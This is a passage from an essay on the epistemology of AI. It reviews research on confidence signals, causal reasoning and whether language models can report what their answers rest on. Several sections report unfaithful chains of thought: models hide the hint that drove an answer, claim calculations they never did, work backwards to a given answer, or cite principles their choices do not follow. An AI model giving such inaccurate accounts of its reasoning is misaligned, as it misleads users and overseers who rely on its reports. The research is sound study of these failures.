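The direction also changed with the task. Directions from science questions and from TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in two of the models, and the science direction did not help on TruthfulQA. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that internal signs of error carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. A model may therefore have separate error signals for different kinds of task, but no general one.

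Even a local internal sign may indicate something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separates hallucinations with no basis in what the model has learned from those caused by a misleading association. The first kind leaves a distinctive internal trace that detectors can find. The second kind looks much like correct recall, because the model's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something.

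This explains how a sense of familiarity can mislead a model. A model asked about an invented city might register that it has nothing to recall, and could decline to answer. But if it is asked for the capital of Australia, it might recall "Sydney" because many texts mention the two together. Its internal state would correctly indicate recall, but the answer would be wrong. A detector of familiar names would not flag the error, since "Australia" and "Sydney" are both very familiar.

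Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether it would answer a question correctly. On the standard evaluation, another model's internal state worked just as well. Such classifiers may therefore mostly be detecting that a question is hard for models in general, and some of the signal may not be specific to the model being tested. But if models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, this test also would not reveal any private information a model had about its own accuracy.

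### Do models act on it?

Older models apparently did not express more doubt when a subject was unfamiliar. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had only the first stage of training, including the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. GPT-2 assigned much lower probability to invented history than to real history, by a factor of 2.5 to 3.9 on the usual measure. Yet it was no more likely to write "I don't know" or "perhaps" when it answered questions on unfamiliar subjects. These models used such phrases where they usually appeared in the training text. Assigning a low probability to a text is also not the same as doubting one's own answer, so the result shows at most that the models had information on which doubt could be based.

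The best evidence that newer models use such signals comes from Google DeepMind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence from its token probabilities, which they first adjusted to be less extreme. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time.

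They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty or subject of the question did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

But GPT-4o used this signal badly. Assuming its answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, which is little better than abstaining at random. Only 69% of the answers it gave were right. If it had used a signal that ranks answers correctly 90% of the time, and answered only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence, at least 81% of those answers would have been right. The prompt may partly explain the poor result, because it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct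 option.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by altering the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They calculated the difference between its states on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and those where it favoured one only slightly. They then added or subtracted this difference as the model worked on new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% when they pushed the model furthest towards low confidence to 7.0% when they pushed it furthest towards high confidence.

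This shows that an internal state controls whether the model answers. It is less clear that this state is confidence in the answer, because the comparison included how strongly the model leaned towards abstaining. Finding and adjusting a general reluctance to answer could produce a similar result. But such reluctance is less likely to be the full explanation, because the confidence that models stated in a separate step also helped predict when they would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities.

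Models also use the signal inconsistently. Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time in the same test, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Gemma mostly did not follow an instruction to abstain below a given confidence until the researchers reworded it.

### Does an unused signal count?

A system can carry information about itself that it cannot use, just as a person cannot tell her own blood pressure without measuring it. If only a researcher with 50 labelled examples can detect a model's doubt, then the researcher, not the model, has learned something about the model's bounds.

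Sosa's account of knowing full well also distinguishes between registering a risk of error and acting on it. A model with an internal signal that rises with the risk of error but has no effect on its answer is like a basketball player who can tell that a shot is out of her range and takes it anyway. GPT-4o's confidence did track the risk and had a weak effect on whether it abstained, so GPT-4o had a partial grasp of its bounds on those questions.

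Under Goldman's no-defeater condition, a model seems to lose its justification for an answer about the botanist if it could reliably check its own doubt when prompted but answers without doing so.

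## Can a system that learns correlations know causes?

A system can learn from past cases when its answers are likely to be wrong, but this may not help it detect mistakes that arise only when people act on those answers. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project nearly made such a mistake with pneumonia patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that fewer of them died.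 A later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that they probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and got to hospital faster.

### A prediction that fails when someone uses it

Some invented numbers show what could have gone wrong. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. The patients with asthma receive intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die without it. Of the other patients, 10% die. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest, so it is perfectly calibrated within both groups.

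The hospital now uses the model to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. All 100 patients with asthma go home, and 20 die instead of five.

The model's 5% depends on the unstated premise that doctors will keep treating patients with asthma as they did before. A manager forecasting next year's deaths under the same care can rely on that premise. But a doctor who uses the figure to decide whom to send home makes it false by changing how those patients are treated. A conformal guarantee would fail too, because the patients sent home are not exchangeable with those in the records.

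To decide well, the hospital needs to know how much intensive care lowers the risk of death for patients with asthma, which is 15 percentage points. More records of the same kind would not solve the problem, because few patients with asthma would have stayed at home, and doctors would probably have chosen the mildest cases. Retraining the model on the new deaths would not solve the problem either. The model would put the risk at 20%, so the hospital would admit patients with asthma again. Their death rate would fall back to 5%, and after the next retraining the hospital would send them home again.

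By a reliabilist's standard, the original model could know that patients with asthma die less often at this hospital, but not that asthma protects people with pneumonia, because that is false.

The real project avoided the mistake because the team could read the program's rules. The project's neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum. The team assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, but had no easy way to find out what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, whose weight for asthma they could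 change.

When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 9,847 patients, it also counted asthma as lowering the risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns too.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The table shows the notation for these levels from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020).

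| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many patients with asthma die? | P(*y* given *x*) |
| Doing | How many would die if the hospital sent them all home? | P(*y* given do(*x*)) |
| Imagining otherwise | Would this patient, who died at home, have survived in intensive care? | P(*yₓ* given *x*′, *y*′) |

In the last row, *x*′ and *y*′ are what happened, and *yₓ* is the outcome there would have been under *x*.

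Bareinboim and colleagues use a *structural causal model* to calculate answers at all three levels. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its causes and from background factors outside the model. It also assigns probabilities to those background factors. To represent an intervention, which sets a variable to a value, they replace that variable's equation with a constant and leave the others unchanged. For instance, they would replace the equation for how doctors choose a treatment with "send home".

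In their worked example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant, and to 10% of the rest.

- **Seeing.** Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not.
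- **Doing.** If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody did, 40% would.
- **Imagining otherwise.** Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have survived with it. Of those who went without it and survived, about 89% would have died if they had taken it.

Anyone who looked only at the survival rates would recommend the drug to everybody, with disastrous results. The doctors' policy saves 44% of patients, more than treating everyone or no one would, because most of the patients they treat are resistant.

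The second and third levels are easy to confuse. *Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates the difference with a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. Someone says "heads" and loses. At the second level, saying "tails" instead of "heads" doesn't change the chance of winning, which is 50% either way. At the third level, given that the coin landed tails, this person would have won by saying "tails".

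### The causal hierarchy theorem

Data from one level almost never settle every question at the next without added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this as the *causal hierarchy theorem*. In their terms, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every structural causal model that matches the true one on all the lower level's probabilities also matches it on the higher level's. The theorem is that the models for which any level collapses form a set of measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random from any smooth distribution is zero.

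One of their examples shows why observations are not enough. Half of a group of patients take a treatment. Half of those who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't. The treatment may do nothing, but the records would look the same if there were four equally common kinds of patient, as follows.

| Took the treatment | Recovered | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
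| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

Giving the treatment to everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% if the treatment does nothing, and raise it to 75% if the table is right. A million more records of the same kind would not show which is true.

A randomised trial can show whether a drug affects recovery on average, because it is an intervention, but it leaves questions about individuals open. Suppose half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering.

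The theorem does not rule out learning about causes from observations. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that researchers often do so by adding assumptions, such as which variables can affect which others. An analyst who knew that doctors sent patients with asthma to intensive care would have good reason not to treat their 5% death rate as the risk they would face at home. The analyst could not learn that fact about doctors from a table of symptoms and deaths alone.

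### Learning the wrong feature

A related problem can arise even when nobody acts on a prediction. In *shortcut learning*, a system learns to rely on a feature that appears alongside the right answer in its training cases but has little to do with what makes that answer right.

Suppose the developers of the bird-naming network train it on a collection in which half the photographs are of gulls. The sea appears in 95% of the gull photographs and in 5% of the others. A network that answered "gull" whenever it detected the sea, regardless of the bird, would be right 95% of the time. It would fail on gulls photographed away from the sea, such as at a rubbish tip, but an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem because the network would do equally well on new photographs from the same collection.

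An intervention would expose the shortcut. The developers could paste the same gull onto a beach, a field and a car park and check whether the answer changed. But this works only if they think to vary the background, and a network can use features nobody has thought of.

### Causal facts in text

Language models learn from a different kind of data: text that includes reports of clinical trials, explanations of mechanisms and warnings about misleading correlations. Caruana and colleagues' paper explains why so few patients with asthma died, so a model trained on it could give the right advice about asthma without seeing any patient records.

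Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, describe a possible "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem. Under the theorem, causal conclusions require causal assumptions as well as observations, but the text a model observes may state those assumptions. In their example, a researcher could infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, given suitable assumptions, while a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia.

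"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" denies that language models perform causal inference when they answer causal questions correctly. It conjectures that they recite causal facts from their training text, which makes them "causal parrots". This would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since text contains false causal claims too.

However, people also learn most causal facts from others. Few people who know that aspirin relieves headaches have run a trial. Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from physical measurements is what we mean by understanding, and that reading an article lacks this. By that standard, a medical student would understand very little of a good textbook. They also accept that a model counts as causal for a given question if it can supply the right fact about an intervention, wherever the fact came from. Their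 argument therefore leaves open the possibility that a model can know causes even if it only repeats what it has read.

A parrot would still have trouble with cases that nobody has written about. It could repeat that air gets colder with altitude, but could not work out what a climber should wear on an invented planet where the air gets warmer. This difference is testable, although a correct answer might still come from a similar story in the training text.

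Language models also get some second-level data when developers train them on their own scored answers, since each score results from something the model did. But this data is mostly about which answers score well. A model could learn from it that people like confident advice about aspirin without learning anything new about what aspirin does. A model that can run experiments, even simulated ones, is in a better position to learn about causes.

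### Must a competent agent have a causal model?

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that broad enough competence requires more than correlations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone then intervenes on the world and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

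If the agent has no regret under any mixture of these interventions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If the agent has a little regret, we can still reconstruct an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, though it may omit weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low.

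The reconstruction works somewhat like finding out what people believe by offering them bets. A researcher asks what the agent would do if an intervention had a 10% chance of happening, then 20%, and so on, until its decision changes. The researcher can then work out the probabilities in the causal model from the points where the agent's decisions change.

The theorem has several assumptions.

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it cannot observe.
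- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, because otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a cause changes the spread of outcomes but leaves the best decision the same.

The third assumption excludes the decision to send patients with asthma home, since that decision affects whether they die. The theorem does cover predicting their risk after someone else has changed their treatment. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to decisions that affect the environment.

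Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To assess these patients well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could do this for every such change would need similar information. The pneumonia model lacked this information, so its predictions were bound to fail after some change in care.

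Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. At each step, the agent sees the state of its environment and chooses an action. It can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, and its probability of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in this estimate is at most

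√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and the agent is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. If it can handle 101 sub-goals, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If it can handle only two, the bound is 1, which is useless. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate world model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof relies on choices between two options. Someone might be offered a bet that a coin will land heads more than 60 times in 100 tosses, or a bet that it will land heads 60 times or fewer. If they prefer the first bet, they must be treating the coin as biased. Similarly, the agent's choice between two incompatible goals shows which one it is more likely to achieve.

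This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can fully observe the current state and reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. In a simulation with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

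The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about the environment's probabilities. The theorem also gives no reason to think that the pneumonia model contains a world model, since the pneumonia model predicts outcomes and does not pursue goals.

A world model of this kind includes second-level information, because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions. But it can leave out some causes. If two quantities always change in the same step, the agent may not need to know which affects the other. Combining their results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

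The causal hierarchy theorem still applies. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data and the assumptions built into a system are not enough to determine what causes what, no training method will make the system robust to every change. Their theorems also assume an agent that can handle changes to every relevant variable, and nobody has shown that any current AI system can do this in the real world.

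Richens and colleagues also say that they draw no deeper conclusion about what an agent knows. They prove that its choices contain the information in a world model, but they don't show that the agent uses this information to plan. Researchers have to look for world models inside the system to find out whether it does.

### How models do on causal tests

Early language models did poorly when a causal question was unfamiliar. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes an earlier test, Corr2Cause, in which models had to say what a list of correlations implies about causes. Seventeen models scored close to chance. Models trained on such questions did well, but not when the variables had new names. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, scored lower on questions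 based on more recent texts.

Newer models appear to do much better. On CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, current reasoning models regularly get over 90% right. Memorizing old questions should not help much, because the program can produce new ones.

But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found shortcuts in the questions. Many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a condition, then ask whether bringing about the condition would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question includes as many as seven. This shortcut uses observed probabilities to answer a question about the effect of an intervention. For Bareinboim and colleagues' drug, comparing 74% with 32% would lead to the wrong conclusion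 that giving everyone the drug would save lives.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It got 87% right. They also trained four open language models, which had scored between 52% and 64% before this training. After 2,000 examples all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The smallest improved about as fast as the largest, as we would expect if they were all learning simple patterns.

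They then removed information from the questions given to five leading models. Removing the description of what causes what and other background lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed one or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes could also have large effects. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

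Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions online. Their results show that a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't quite show that the models can't reason causally. A careful person who no longer had the causal description would also guess by comparing the probabilities, and would usually be right. Even with one probability removed, some guesses are still better than chance. If 90% of treated patients recover and the recovery rate for untreated patients is missing, "the treatment helps" is still a good guess.

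They also tested leading models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and chance is 50%. The random forest from CLadder got 79.1% right, so CounterBench seems to have shortcuts too, which the language models were not using.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. A model writes an explanation, and GPT-5.4 breaks it into causal steps. One score is the share of steps that the explanation properly supports. The other measures how well the explanation covers the important mechanisms and sticks to the imagined premise. GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the two scores, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

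The questions have no single right answer, so these figures are not the share that the models got right. The judge came from the same company as the top-scoring model. Many of the questions came from public websites where people discuss them, so a model might have seen some of the answers. The results suggest that models leave gaps in long causal stories, but Wang and colleagues give no human score, so the results don't show that people would leave fewer.

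Neither kind of test clearly separates recalling causes from working them out. Questions like the one about the drug, but with invented diseases and treatments, would do this better, because comparing the survival rates gives the wrong answer and the model has no fact to recall. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) uses real data instead, and scores the assumptions and method a model chooses separately from the effect it calculates, so bad reasoning can be detected even when the number is right.

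## Can a system say what its answers rest on?

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* scores the method a model states, which may not be the one it used to reach its answer. People also give reasons other than the ones they acted on. Suppose a juror hears strong fingerprint evidence against a defendant but votes to convict because of the tattoo on his neck. When asked for her reasons, she cites the fingerprints, which justify the verdict but were not why she voted for it.

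Another juror might cite the fingerprints in the same words and have actually been persuaded by them. The clerk could tell the two apart only by changing the evidence. Without the fingerprints, the first juror would still convict, but the second would acquit.

A language model generates an explanation in the same way as the answer it explains, and training favours explanations that resemble the ones people write or like. The explanation therefore shows which grounds the model can cite. To find out whether those grounds produced the answer, researchers have to change the prompt or look inside the model.

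### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. They found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the total at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

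They then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own method for adding during training.

The model also uses the last-digit route outside arithmetic. When it completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it uses the same component to predict that the year, 1995, ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this component with the one for adding 9 and 9, and the prediction changed to 1998. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the two routes may be only part of the computation.

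The schoolbook method and the two routes each give good reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95. The model reached that answer by the two routes, but its explanation described the schoolbook method.

### When written reasoning omits the real reason

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. It is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives examples of faithful and unfaithful chains of thought. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal states included the intermediate step it wrote down. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that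 led there.

Researchers can also use hints to test a model without looking inside it. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as the user's own opinion. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

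These rates depend partly on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also counted keywords and found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may simply leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

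Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model that has to multiply two long numbers on the page uses the written steps to get the result. On easier questions, it may settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasons for it.

The newest models are hard to compare on faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which do report some, measure it differently.

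### Do stated reasons predict choices?

A model that ignores hints would pass Young's test without having to explain anything. Ordinary decisions give a broader test. In their June 2026 study, Freedman and Toni fitted an equation to models' choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. In 61% of cases, the attribute that a model named as decisive was also the decisive one in the equation. A guess would often have matched too, because at most three of the four attributes can favour the chosen option.

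Some of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. When the equation gave one attribute a clear lead, models named a different one only 11% of the time, compared with 42% when the top two were nearly level. For 314 mismatches, Freedman and Toni also tested what happened when an attribute was removed from the prompt. Removing the one the equation ranked highest changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. The stated reasons therefore had some connection to the choice, but the equation better identified which attribute affected it.

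Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help anyone predict what a model will do next. For instance, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its verdict on a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

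(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations were clearly informative, but 5% to 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

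Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

They take the small advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. But a model could have this advantage without observing its own decision. For example, a model that generally gives great weight to age will tend both to decide by age and to mention age in its explanations. And most of the benefit came from explanations that an outsider could have written.

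Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence of privileged access. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training improved the models' predictions, including on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. Larger models may have some access that these two lack, but any advantage seems slight.

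In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, the model Gemma 3 had to describe code that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts it gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not serve as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. This explanation is useful because a programmer who knows that misleading names cause the error can predict where the model will make it again. Finding the cause took experiments, though. Three tools for reading a model's internal states did not help another model predict the effects of such changes. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them.

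### From the prompt or from memory?

A simpler question is whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from the model's training. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds needs to know whether the answer is based on that airline's policy or on what the chatbot learned about other airlines.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) showed that a model's internal states contain information about whether an answer came from the passage it was given or from its memory. They created prompts that left only one possible source, deleting a name from the passage if the model already knew it and leaving it in if the model did not. Probes trained on the internal states of three small models then identified the source with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68,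 so the wording only partly revealed the source.

Models also made more mistakes when they used the wrong source. When a model had to answer from memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, its risk of error was up to 70% higher. But these findings come from an outside probe, and a model might be unable to report what the probe detects.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) describe an October test of four models' reports about where their answers came from. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?", then asked whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Given "The capital of France is Tokyo", for example, a model would answer "Tokyo" and name the document as its source.

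The model might have worked this out by looking at the document again. A model stores internal numbers for every token it has processed and draws on them later. To test whether the model was rereading the document, Afendulev and colleagues waited until it had answered, then deleted the document's numbers or replaced them with those for an irrelevant one. No report changed. They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the numbers for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report changed to match the run the numbers came from, although the document and all the words stayed the same.

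So these reports depend on a trace of how the model produced its answer, whereas no one found such a dependence for the sum of 36 and 59. But the trace may record only that a relevant document was available. A model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" names the document as its source, even though it would have given the same answer without it. The researchers also kept only the runs in which the model initially gave the expected report, so their results can explain how the reports arise but can't show how often they are right in ordinary use.

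### Noticing an inserted thought

The most direct way to test whether a model can observe its own states is to change one and ask the model about it. In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) identified the pattern of internal numbers that represents a concept, added it while the model worked on something unrelated, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. The model could not learn the answer by rereading the conversation, because the concept did not appear there.

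Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, according to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025). VentureBeat reported that models often missed weak insertions, and that strong insertions could take over their output. Lindsey told the outlet that the experiments were "on hard mode" because training had never prepared Claude for such a task. Even when a model named the right concept, it often added details that the researchers could not verify and that were probably invented.

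A 20% success rate is still informative if models rarely claim to notice something when nothing is there. Some of the models in these experiments often raised such false alarms. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms. A user could trust a "yes" from such a model but would learn little from a "no". The paper also finds that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training.

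Detecting an inserted concept is also easier in one respect than explaining an answer. A model that detects an inserted thought about volcanoes only has to report that the thought is present, but to explain an answer it would have to report which of the many things present caused that answer.

### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices by citing plausible causes, which is why observers tend to guess the same reasons. Mayne and colleagues' table fits that pattern fairly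 well.

Chicken sexers have the opposite problem. They sort day-old chicks by sex quickly and with very few mistakes. Many cannot explain how they do it, but someone else sometimes can. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar told beginners which small structure to look at and what shape to look for. The beginners' scores on a set of photographs rose from slightly above chance to about expert level.

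If knowledge required grounds that the knower can report, an expert chick sexer would not know that the chick in her hand is female, and most people would not know who is at the door when they recognise a friend's face. That makes the requirement too strict. A defender could relax it by asking only that the sexer be able to say she is nearly always right. But that statement describes her bounds, not her grounds, and a sexer on her first successful day could not make it.

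The shoppers' judgement was worse than the sexer's because it relied on an item's position on the table, which is no sign of quality. Their choice would have been just as poor if they had correctly reported what influenced it. By the same reasoning, Claude can know that 36 and 59 make 95, because the routes that produced the answer are reliable. A model that adopts a hinted answer may also know it if the hint was good evidence, such as an expert's opinion, but not if the hint was a visual pattern in the prompt.

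The false report matters more to the people who rely on it, because anyone who believed GPT-5.2's stated principle of not intervening would have predicted its next choice wrongly.

### A proof that states every premise

In mathematics, an answer can come with a proof that anyone can check without knowing how the author found it. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Every step must follow by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or results already proved, and a small program rejects the proof if any step does not. A proof in Lean therefore cannot rest on an unstated premise the way the pneumonia model's predictions did.

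The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to the community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

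The hypothesis is therefore true, and people can believe it without trusting Claude. They do have to check that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is far shorter than the proof. After that, Claude's record on other problems and its reports about its own thinking are irrelevant. Someone who accepts the theorem because Lean has checked the proof has better grounds than most people have for most of what they know, even if they cannot follow any of it.

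The proof shows why the hypothesis is true, but not why Claude tried one approach and not another. Alpöge guided the work until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude's account of that last stretch might be accurate, or it might be wrong, as its account of carrying the 1 was. The certificate also doesn't show how well Claude could have judged the proof's correctness before the computer checked it.

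## What does understanding require beyond correct answers?

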